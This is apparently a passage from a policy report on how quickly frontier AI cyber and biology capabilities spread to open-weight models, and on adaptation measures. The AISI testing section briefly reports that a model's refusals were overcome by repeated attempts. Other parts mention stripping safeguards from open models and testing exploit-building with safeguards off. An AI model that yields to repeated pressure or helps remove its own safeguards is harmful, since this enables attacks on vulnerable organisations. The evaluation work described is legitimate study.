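Meanwhile, on 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, and its source cited security concerns. OpenAI agreed, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It linked the arrangement to the framework the government was building under the June order, so cyber capability probably prompted this request too. The limit lasted about two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6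 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July.

By August the framework was ready, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping a test secret, since a developer cannot train a model to fall just short of a test it has never seen. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the NSA's director raises the threshold as models improve. They therefore cannot tell whether the framework targets the frontier and will keep covering a few companies, or targets a fixed capability and will cover more companies every year.

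Anthropic's own proposals would measure capability against what is already available. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of methods that defeat a model's safeguards. A method scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, already offer the ability it unlocks, so its score would fall as that ability spread. This makes sense for judging whether blocking one company's model still protects anybody, but the score is a poor measure of how dangerous the ability is.

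Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined such legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part would make a leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because this rule covers internal use, it could apply to a model that the public never sees. Legislators would still have to decide how to measure "much stronger".

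These arrangements are hardest to apply to open-weight models. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), published in July, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, expected the government to apply its capability threshold to them too. He thought the most likely next step was a ban or an indefinite delay for any open-weight model clearly better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. He opposed this, partly because a criminal could still get the model from a country that allowed it. A review before release can work only while the developer is willing to wait and nobody else has published a model with the same capabilities.

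## How long a frontier capability takes to spread

When a government holds back a leading model, it gains only as much time as others need to get the same capability. Researchers call this time the gap or the lag, but they use these terms for three different waits. Most recent estimates put the wait for an open-weight model that matches the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) at three to seven months, and the wait for one that also runs on a home computer at six to twelve. A small organisation might wait anywhere from one year to nearly six before it can afford to train such a model itself.

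The relevant delay depends on who poses the danger. A criminal who can rent a server only has to wait until the weights are released, while one who doesn't want any company to see the work may have to wait until the model can run on home hardware. The cost of training matters most if nobody releases the weights.

### From scores to months

Many estimates of the open-weight lag come from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index resembles the common scale that Ho and colleagues built to study algorithmic progress. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. To convert an open model's score into a lag in months, Epoch AI looks up when closed models reached the same score.

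In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the record scores of open-weight models with those of all models and measured how many months the open-weight models lagged. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reported as around three. The lag varied widely. It took about 14 months for an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which averaged four tests, did not find open models level with the frontier until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o.

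Epoch AI changed its method in May 2026 and got an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. On 1 May, for example, the best open-weight model with a score was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.5. Going by the scores alone, the last date on which no closed model was better than K2.6 was 17 November, so the gap on 1 May was 5.4 months.

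Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resamples the results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro, the gap on 1 May would fall to 4.7 months, because no model surpassed Gemini 3 Pro until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This standard is generous, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

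The difference in scores gives yet another answer. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year:

lag = 8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The same index therefore gives a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method. The change from three months to four between the two reports is too small to show that open models fell further behind. Comparisons with later figures may be even harder, because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026.

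All these figures measure how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, so they don't show how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody knew when an open model would do the same.

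They also measure the lag from a model's release, which may be long after the company first had the capability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese company Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. The lag would be longer if measured from the day a closed model first worked in the laboratory. A government could use those extra months to prepare, but only if the company told it what the model could do.

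### Britain's cyber tests

A general index includes many skills that raise little concern, such as school mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, covers only the ability to attack computer systems.

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suited to a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

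AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Most models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
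|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 a task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 a task |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 a run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 a run |

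AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the new range depends heavily on GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

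AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The results do not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that did well on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

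Other limits of the test suggest that the open models were slightly more capable than their results showed. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them, as a determined attacker would. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts. AISI also warns against extending the result to other capabilities, such as biology.

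An attacker who waits for the open model will often pay less to use it as well. GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much per task as the model it matched. For V4-Pro, the cost per task fell by a factor of about 45 in five months, far more than the 5 to 10 times a year that *The Price of Progress* found for benchmark performance in general. These per-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time. They also use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

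Epoch AI's cyber index gives a slightly longer lag. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That overlaps with AISI's range, but the two results do not settle whether the gap is still narrowing.

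### Public tests and private ones

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune models to the questions or the questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models fall further behind closed ones on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. One 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put open models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

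The most likely explanation is that developers of open models target the published benchmarks more directly. If so, open models are further behind on tasks that no benchmark covers than the public scores suggest.

Testing problems could also explain some of the difference, though it seems too large for them to explain all of it. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the model's developer, and an open model can score lower if the host sets it up incorrectly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised closed models' scores. A government preparing defences would still be safer planning on the shorter figure, since an open model can be dangerous at one task while lagging at most others.

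### Running it at home

An open-weight model can be far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 uses a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up roughly 380 gigabytes, the combined memory of twelve top gaming cards. A small company could buy or rent enough hardware, but few people have it at home.

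In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far behind the frontier a model has to be to fit on one such card. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 29.8 gibibytes (GiB) in the units that computers use, and cost under $2,500. Epoch AI added up three demands on the memory:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, and takes about 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens. Overhead takes another 2 GiB. That leaves room for a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters.

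The best models of that size trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on a composite index, by 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months but thought it might really be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Long answers also take up more memory. At 20,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a model that reasons at length, the cache grows to 15 GiB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits shrinks to about 25 billion parameters.

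Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer measurement for home hardware in late November 2026, but the scores Epoch published in May allow a rough check of the older range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is small enough for the same card, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was just over ten months behind. This is one model with a wide margin of error, but it suggests that the older range still holds for general ability. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for cyber capabilities or for help with biology.

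### Why months and not years

Individuals can download a model close to the frontier after a few months. If everyone had to train their own models, a small organisation would wait one to six years for a frontier capability, and an individual would wait about twice as long.

They can do so because the companies that release the best open weights are not small. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7×10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, just under the European threshold of 10^25. At the H100 prices used earlier, that run would cost about $14 million, excluding experiments and staff. Such companies can also raise a great deal of money from investors. KrASIA reports that by late June 2026 Z.ai's shares had risen by more than 2,000 per cent since they began trading in January.

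Companies of this size can stay fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These companies also use less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, and its error range overlaps with that of GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, imply that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute as Moonshot.

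In the simple model of Pilz and colleagues, an individual gets a capability well after a secondary actor such as DeepSeek. When that actor publishes its weights, however, the individual gets the capability the same day and pays only to run it, which can be very cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent about $1,000 on compute to have GLM-5.3 turn a published fix for the Firefox browser into a working attack on people who had not yet received the update.

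The short lag therefore depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their models' weights. If they all stopped, an individual who could not steal a model would have to wait for training to become affordable, which could take years. But the lag would stay short for everyone if even one company kept publishing the weights of models near the frontier.

### Sudden jumps

Open models can take longer to match a sudden jump in capability than their average lag suggests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at building exploits. Epoch AI put it about 7 months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open models had kept to their usual pace, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up, which is their usual lag of 4 to 7 months plus 7 months for the jump.

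Tests in early summer gave no sign that open-weight models would catch up faster. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned in July that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

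An open-weight model came close to matching Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits in less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights later that month. In September, Anthropic's researchers reported that it could build complete exploits by itself, much as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 harder tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

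Four successes in a hundred is a small number, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. However, Epoch AI's Firefox experiments also showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks. Starting from a published fix is easier, though, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

The length of the lag depends on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That was better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Mythos Preview, so there was no lag on CyberGym. The lag was nearly five months for building exploits and six to seven months on the average of Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks. The average therefore overstated the lag for the ability that had caused the most alarm.

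Z.ai's method may explain the speed. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it reused GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai therefore did not have to pay for another large pre-training run or wait for the chips to do it. A capability jump that followers can reproduce through post-training may spread within months, while one that depends on a much larger base model would probably take longer. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind a jump is until someone reproduces it.

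The leads created by earlier jumps in capability varied widely in length. GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for about 14 months. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, appeared in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its benchmark scores just over four months later. Both cases fall within the period for which Epoch AI calculated an average lag of 3.5 months. A government facing the next jump might have a year before open models catch up, as with GPT-4, but it would be unwise to count on more than four or five months.

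## Tools for capabilities that many actors hold

If open-weight models catch up with the next jump in capability in four or five months, a government has little chance of stopping them, but it can still make the capability less useful to someone who wants to do harm. Suppliers can refuse dangerous orders, software companies can repair the flaws an attacker would use, and health services can stockpile medicines. Researchers call these measures societal adaptation, and they work the same way whether an attacker trained the model, downloaded it or stole it.

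### From a capability to its harm

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues set out a framework for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Compute controls and a model's built-in safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, once the capability has spread. It can make the dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage if it succeeds (remedy).

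Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick particular employees into giving access to a computer system. If the target is an arms manufacturer, the initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's secret files. The wider damage follows when a hostile state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

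To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can threaten to prosecute. To defend against it, the company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. The company can also prepare a remedy in advance by planting false documents among the real ones. The government can also discourage the company's engineers from going to work for the buyer, because stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

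A simple formula shows why it helps to act at several points:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, causing $100 million in damage. The spread of a new model then triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, raising the damage to $600 million. Halving any one of the three factors would cut the damage only to $300 million, but halving all three would cut it to $75 million, less than before the model spread. This estimate is optimistic, because criminals who fail against a manufacturer may try one of its suppliers instead.

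The table applies the framework to two dangers that are fixed-capability targets. Bernardi and colleagues suggest the measures for infrastructure, and the measures for pathogens come from Toner and from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for resilience over restriction.

| | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
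|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers; earlier detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders; tracking of dangerous materials |
| Defence | Finding and repairing flaws; sharing warnings between operators | Protective equipment; disease monitoring; vaccines |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed restarts; compensation | Treatments; factories that can quickly expand production |

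Some of these measures work much better against some attackers than others. Bernardi and colleagues note that a terrorist group may be more willing than a state to attack infrastructure because it fears retaliation less, so threats of punishment will do less to deter it. Remedies can repair some kinds of damage, such as a power grid failure, but they can't make up for a million deaths.

Societies adapt to dangerous technologies, but usually slowly. In Britain, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths, but the country took decades to act on what doctors knew about smoking. Societies have much less time to adapt to a capability that spreads in months.

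### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for this work the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI, and it ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

An early forecast can make the buffer longer than the lag between closed and open models, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. For Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, the lag was just under five months. If someone had foreseen that skill three months before Anthropic announced it, and Z.ai had waited two more months to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, defenders would have had a buffer of about ten months.

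Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer: better forecasting and a short delay before wide release. Forecasting is less controversial because it doesn't restrict anyone's access to a model. Toner recommends uplift trials, which compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help. She thought that by 2025 companies' tests had already given clear enough warning about novices making known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices real help. On that view, governments should have been preparing ever since.

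The record in computer security is worse. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said that Mythos's hacking skills were an unintended result of training it to write better code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in *The Defender's Window* that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do to real systems. When the developer doesn't foresee a capability, the buffer can't begin until the model exists.

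Frontier oversight could provide some warning. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to report their compute use and register large training runs, which would indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear. But such a register would probably not have provided warning of GLM-5.3, whose gains came from post-training an existing base model.

Delay is harder to judge, as a case from late November 2026 shows. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a postponed release that gives researchers time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a delay of at least six weeks to the model's training. Anthropic's chief executive said the delay could be longer if the company was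 not satisfied with its progress by January.

The difference matters for the buffer because a company that postpones a release can study the finished model in the meantime and tell defenders what to expect. If it postpones training instead, it can work on its safeguards, but it has no finished model to learn from.

A delay at one closed laboratory slows the spread of a capability only if the developers catching up to it depend on its model, for example because they train on the model's output. The most direct way to slow the spread is therefore for developers of open-weight models to wait before publishing them. In 2026, those developers are usually Chinese and outside the reach of American or European law.

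Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. Several threats might arrive together, or the necessary repairs might prove too difficult. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people already have much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

### Screening and medicine

An attacker who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at these later steps. The best-known measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specialist companies that sell it to laboratories can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer before filling a suspicious order.

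DNA suppliers must do the screening, but governments probably have to require it, because a careful attacker will go to a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, included screening rules. The checks are quick to run. Most of the delay would come from writing a rule, extending it to foreign suppliers, and covering the machines that laboratories can use to make their own DNA.

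The argument for screening is good because it rests on how an attack works, and it holds even for attackers who use no AI. But we can't learn from it how many attackers screening would stop. To find out, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and see where the controls fail. Without regular tests like these, a government would be relying on suppliers' own accounts of how well they screen.

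Medical countermeasures take longer. Toner's list includes a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly expand production of whatever is needed. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch, but its logic is sound. Nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose, so broad preparations are more useful than a vaccine against a single pathogen.

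Health agencies would have to pay for most of this, because a company can't count on selling a drug for an outbreak that may never come. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but it took more than twice as long as an open-weight model took to come close to Mythos Preview. Most people in the world then waited many more months for a dose. A government can stockpile masks and other protective equipment much sooner, without knowing what the pathogen will be.

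The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, matters most here. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers, and its practical differences from software support that warning. A software company can send the same repair to a million computers overnight at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine maker has to produce every dose and persuade people to take it. In biology, then, a government should not expect to defeat attackers just by having a better model, and it has more reason to rely on screening and on supplies bought in advance.

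### Letting defenders go first

The new capability can help defenders as well as attackers, because both need to find flaws in computer systems. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had anything as good. Just Security reports that the programme had 11 founding partners, including Apple and Amazon Web Services.

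This is the quickest of the main tools, because a company can grant access in a day. People disagree about who should get it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some security experts and developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) wanted every defender to have Mythos. It also reported the concern that one company was in effect deciding who received one of the most advanced hacking tools ever made.

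OpenAI proposed broader access in a nine-page plan published in April. According to TechInformed, the plan has several tiers of access, and users who pass OpenAI's checks get more capable models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI meant the plan to include state and local governments and smaller infrastructure operators, not just a few large firms.

Saxe objects more strongly, arguing that attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse and can cut them off. They can download an open model, remove its safeguards and train it further for attacks, so restrictions on the closed model fall mainly on legitimate users. *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* also criticises the practice of passing security questions to a weaker model, since start-ups and independent researchers build defences too. Security leaders at companies including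 Adobe, Zoom and Sophos asked the Commerce Department to reverse its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

Saxe's argument is strongest once an open model is nearly as good as the closed one. It is weaker in the first few months, when an attacker who evades the monitoring gets something that isn't available anywhere else. For building exploits, that period lasted from April to August. Even then, at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. A head start of a few months for the makers of widely used software still seems worth having, provided that they use it and that the restriction ends when the head start does.

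The partners did use it. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) said that they had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but admitted that this had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but the work that follows had not kept up.

Both companies have since tried to help people outside the initial group. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and it sends engineers to organisations that protect power, water and transport systems. OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which experts check a model's findings before the software's maintainers see them. Many projects have only a few maintainers, and unchecked reports could overwhelm them. OpenAI estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of modern software is open source. It has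 committed $17 million in credits for the use of its models, about a three-thousandth of what it has committed to computing power for 2026.

### The patch gap

A patch protects only the people who install it. The time between its release and its installation is called the patch gap, and it is dangerous because attackers can use the patch to find the weakness in the old version. Epoch AI's Firefox attack with GLM-5.3 exploited this gap. Anthropic had similar results with its own public models after turning off their safeguards, although those models built fewer attacks than Mythos Preview did.

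Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, as Anthropic points out, because it downloads updates in the background without waiting for the user to act. Many other systems stay unrepaired for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Attackers need much less time. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reported in September that attackers had begun to use a critical flaw in GitLab, a system companies use to store and manage their code, a day after it became public. The case shows how little time organisations can have to repair a flaw, but it is not evidence of what AI adds, because attackers were sometimes that fast before AI could help them.

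Early access for defenders can make this problem worse for a while. Each time a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw, the published repair shows attackers what to exploit on systems that haven't installed it. The users who are slowest to install repairs may have been safer when nobody knew about the flaw. Defenders still need to find and fix these flaws, because attackers with open models will find them too. But a programme that funds finding flaws and not installing repairs may help the best-run companies at the expense of everyone else.

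Software makers therefore have to send out automatic updates, and operators have to accept them. Updating is hardest for the machines that run power stations and water systems, where it may interrupt a service people depend on. IAPS wants governments to fund the search for flaws in open-source software and to extend programmes like Glasswing to the operators of these systems.

Large technology companies are automating more of the work. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, checks and fixes flaws in the company's systems, and names Cloudflare and Google among others exploring the same approach. The "defender's window" is OpenAI's term for the adaptation buffer in computer security. The company expects AI-assisted attacks to become much more widespread within months, and its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*,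 asks hospitals, water companies and others to act before then. The warning may still be right, but OpenAI sells models to defenders and so has a commercial reason to urge them to hurry.

A small water company can't build a Defense Factory, but it can take the basic steps on Saxe's list, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, taking administration pages off the public internet, replacing software with known flaws, and dividing its network so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything. Saxe says that neglecting steps like these lets attackers into most networks. None of the steps requires a frontier model, and most were standard advice years ago. Since operators have already had years to take them, it would be unwise to assume that they will now do so in five months.

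### Does defence win in the end?

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI won't close the gap between attack and defence, because a defender has to block every way in and an attacker needs only one.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own code and can test it before release. The same reasoning applies when both sides have the same AI model.

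The fuzzing precedent suits a company that tests its own products, but it doesn't help a hospital that hasn't updated its computers since last year. Fuzzers mostly find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can also build attacks that exploit them. Attackers therefore need to do less of the skilled work that used to protect organisations that are slow to update.

Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* reports that many researchers at Anthropic expect an eventual stable state in which AI helps defenders more than attackers, after a transition that could be long and rough. Clinton said in a talk on 24 June 2026 that advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). In his summary in the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), he predicts that software will stop shipping with security flaws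 in two to five years, because every developer will check new code with a model like Mythos. He calls this a permanent advantage for defenders.

People also attribute to Clinton a warning that about 18 hard months would follow the arrival of such open models. Neither the summary nor Converge Digest's account of the talk includes that figure, which may come from another talk or from confusion with a different estimate. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic expected others to have equivalent capabilities within six to 18 months, but that is an estimate of when rivals would catch up, not how long the hard period would last.

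The estimate of 7 to 10 months was too long for at least one important skill. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is skilled at building exploits, only seven weeks after Clinton spoke. Alex Stamos, a security executive, came closer with his April estimate of about six months, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Clinton's other forecast implies a difficult period longer than 18 months. If open models could build such exploits by August 2026 and new software becomes free of security flaws between mid-2028 and mid-2031, attackers will have the advantage of existing flaws for about two to five years. Old software will still be running in many places after that.

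### October 2026

These forecasts had their first real test in October 2026, two months after GLM-5.3, when several serious flaws became public within days of each other. Some people began to call the month "Black October".

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) described two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Both let an attacker run programs on someone else's server, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. News of the flaws leaked before patches were ready, so the maintainers had to schedule emergency fixes. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported a flaw that scored the full 10. An attacker could use it without an account, and it affected versions going back 12 years. It affected the copies of GitLab that customers run on their own servers, so each customer had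 to install the fix.

In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) lists several more incidents from the same few days, including one in which somebody posted flaws in Linux to the wrong group chat. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, and the leaks suggest this custom was under strain.

Harm done is the measure that matters, though it is slower to appear and harder to count than disclosures. A surge in disclosures doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it can come from defenders clearing out old mistakes or from attackers getting caught. Nor does a flaw's age show whether AI found it, even if people had missed it for 12 years.

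In April, Nathan Lambert publicly criticised what he called fearmongering about open-weight models. Some weeks before the October disclosures, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in the spring. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. He contrasted this with predictions such as Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in criminals' hands would be "an actual disaster".

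Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for a change that would require a great deal of money and work from the software industry. He still thought people tend to underrate how many things must go right for an attacker. In Epoch AI's Firefox example, the attacker also has to get a victim with an old version to visit a particular website. The trouble had so far been confined to companies that run large digital services, and he took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was coping.

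Lambert deserves credit for making a claim that events could refute. They haven't so far, but two months is a short test. Anthropic says that state-backed groups have spent years gaining footholds in important systems so that they can disrupt them later, and such harm would not show up in the autumn's news. The October evidence counts against an immediate collapse, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two years.

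### Who pays for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience even though they expect attackers to gain from AI for a time and think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They object to restriction because it relies on a single barrier. If a new discovery makes dangerous models cheap to train, that barrier fails everywhere at once. Measures such as better hospital defenses and DNA order screening would remain, and a society that had not prepared them would suffer the most.

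They also admit that governments have done far too little. Restriction takes one decision by the executive branch and burdens a few companies, while resilience takes legislation, money, and cooperation between many agencies and thousands of organisations, which the American government in particular has not been good at. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly criticises Washington and the industry for putting their resources into limiting access while underfunding the measures that would help in the long run.

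This admission weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If governments are bad at building resilience, a plan that depends on it may fail for the same reasons as past efforts. Their main precedent also involved learning from damage. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could take down leading shopping sites, and better defences came afterwards. A country can withstand attacks on shops while it learns to prevent them, but the first engineered pandemic might do too much harm for that approach to be acceptable.

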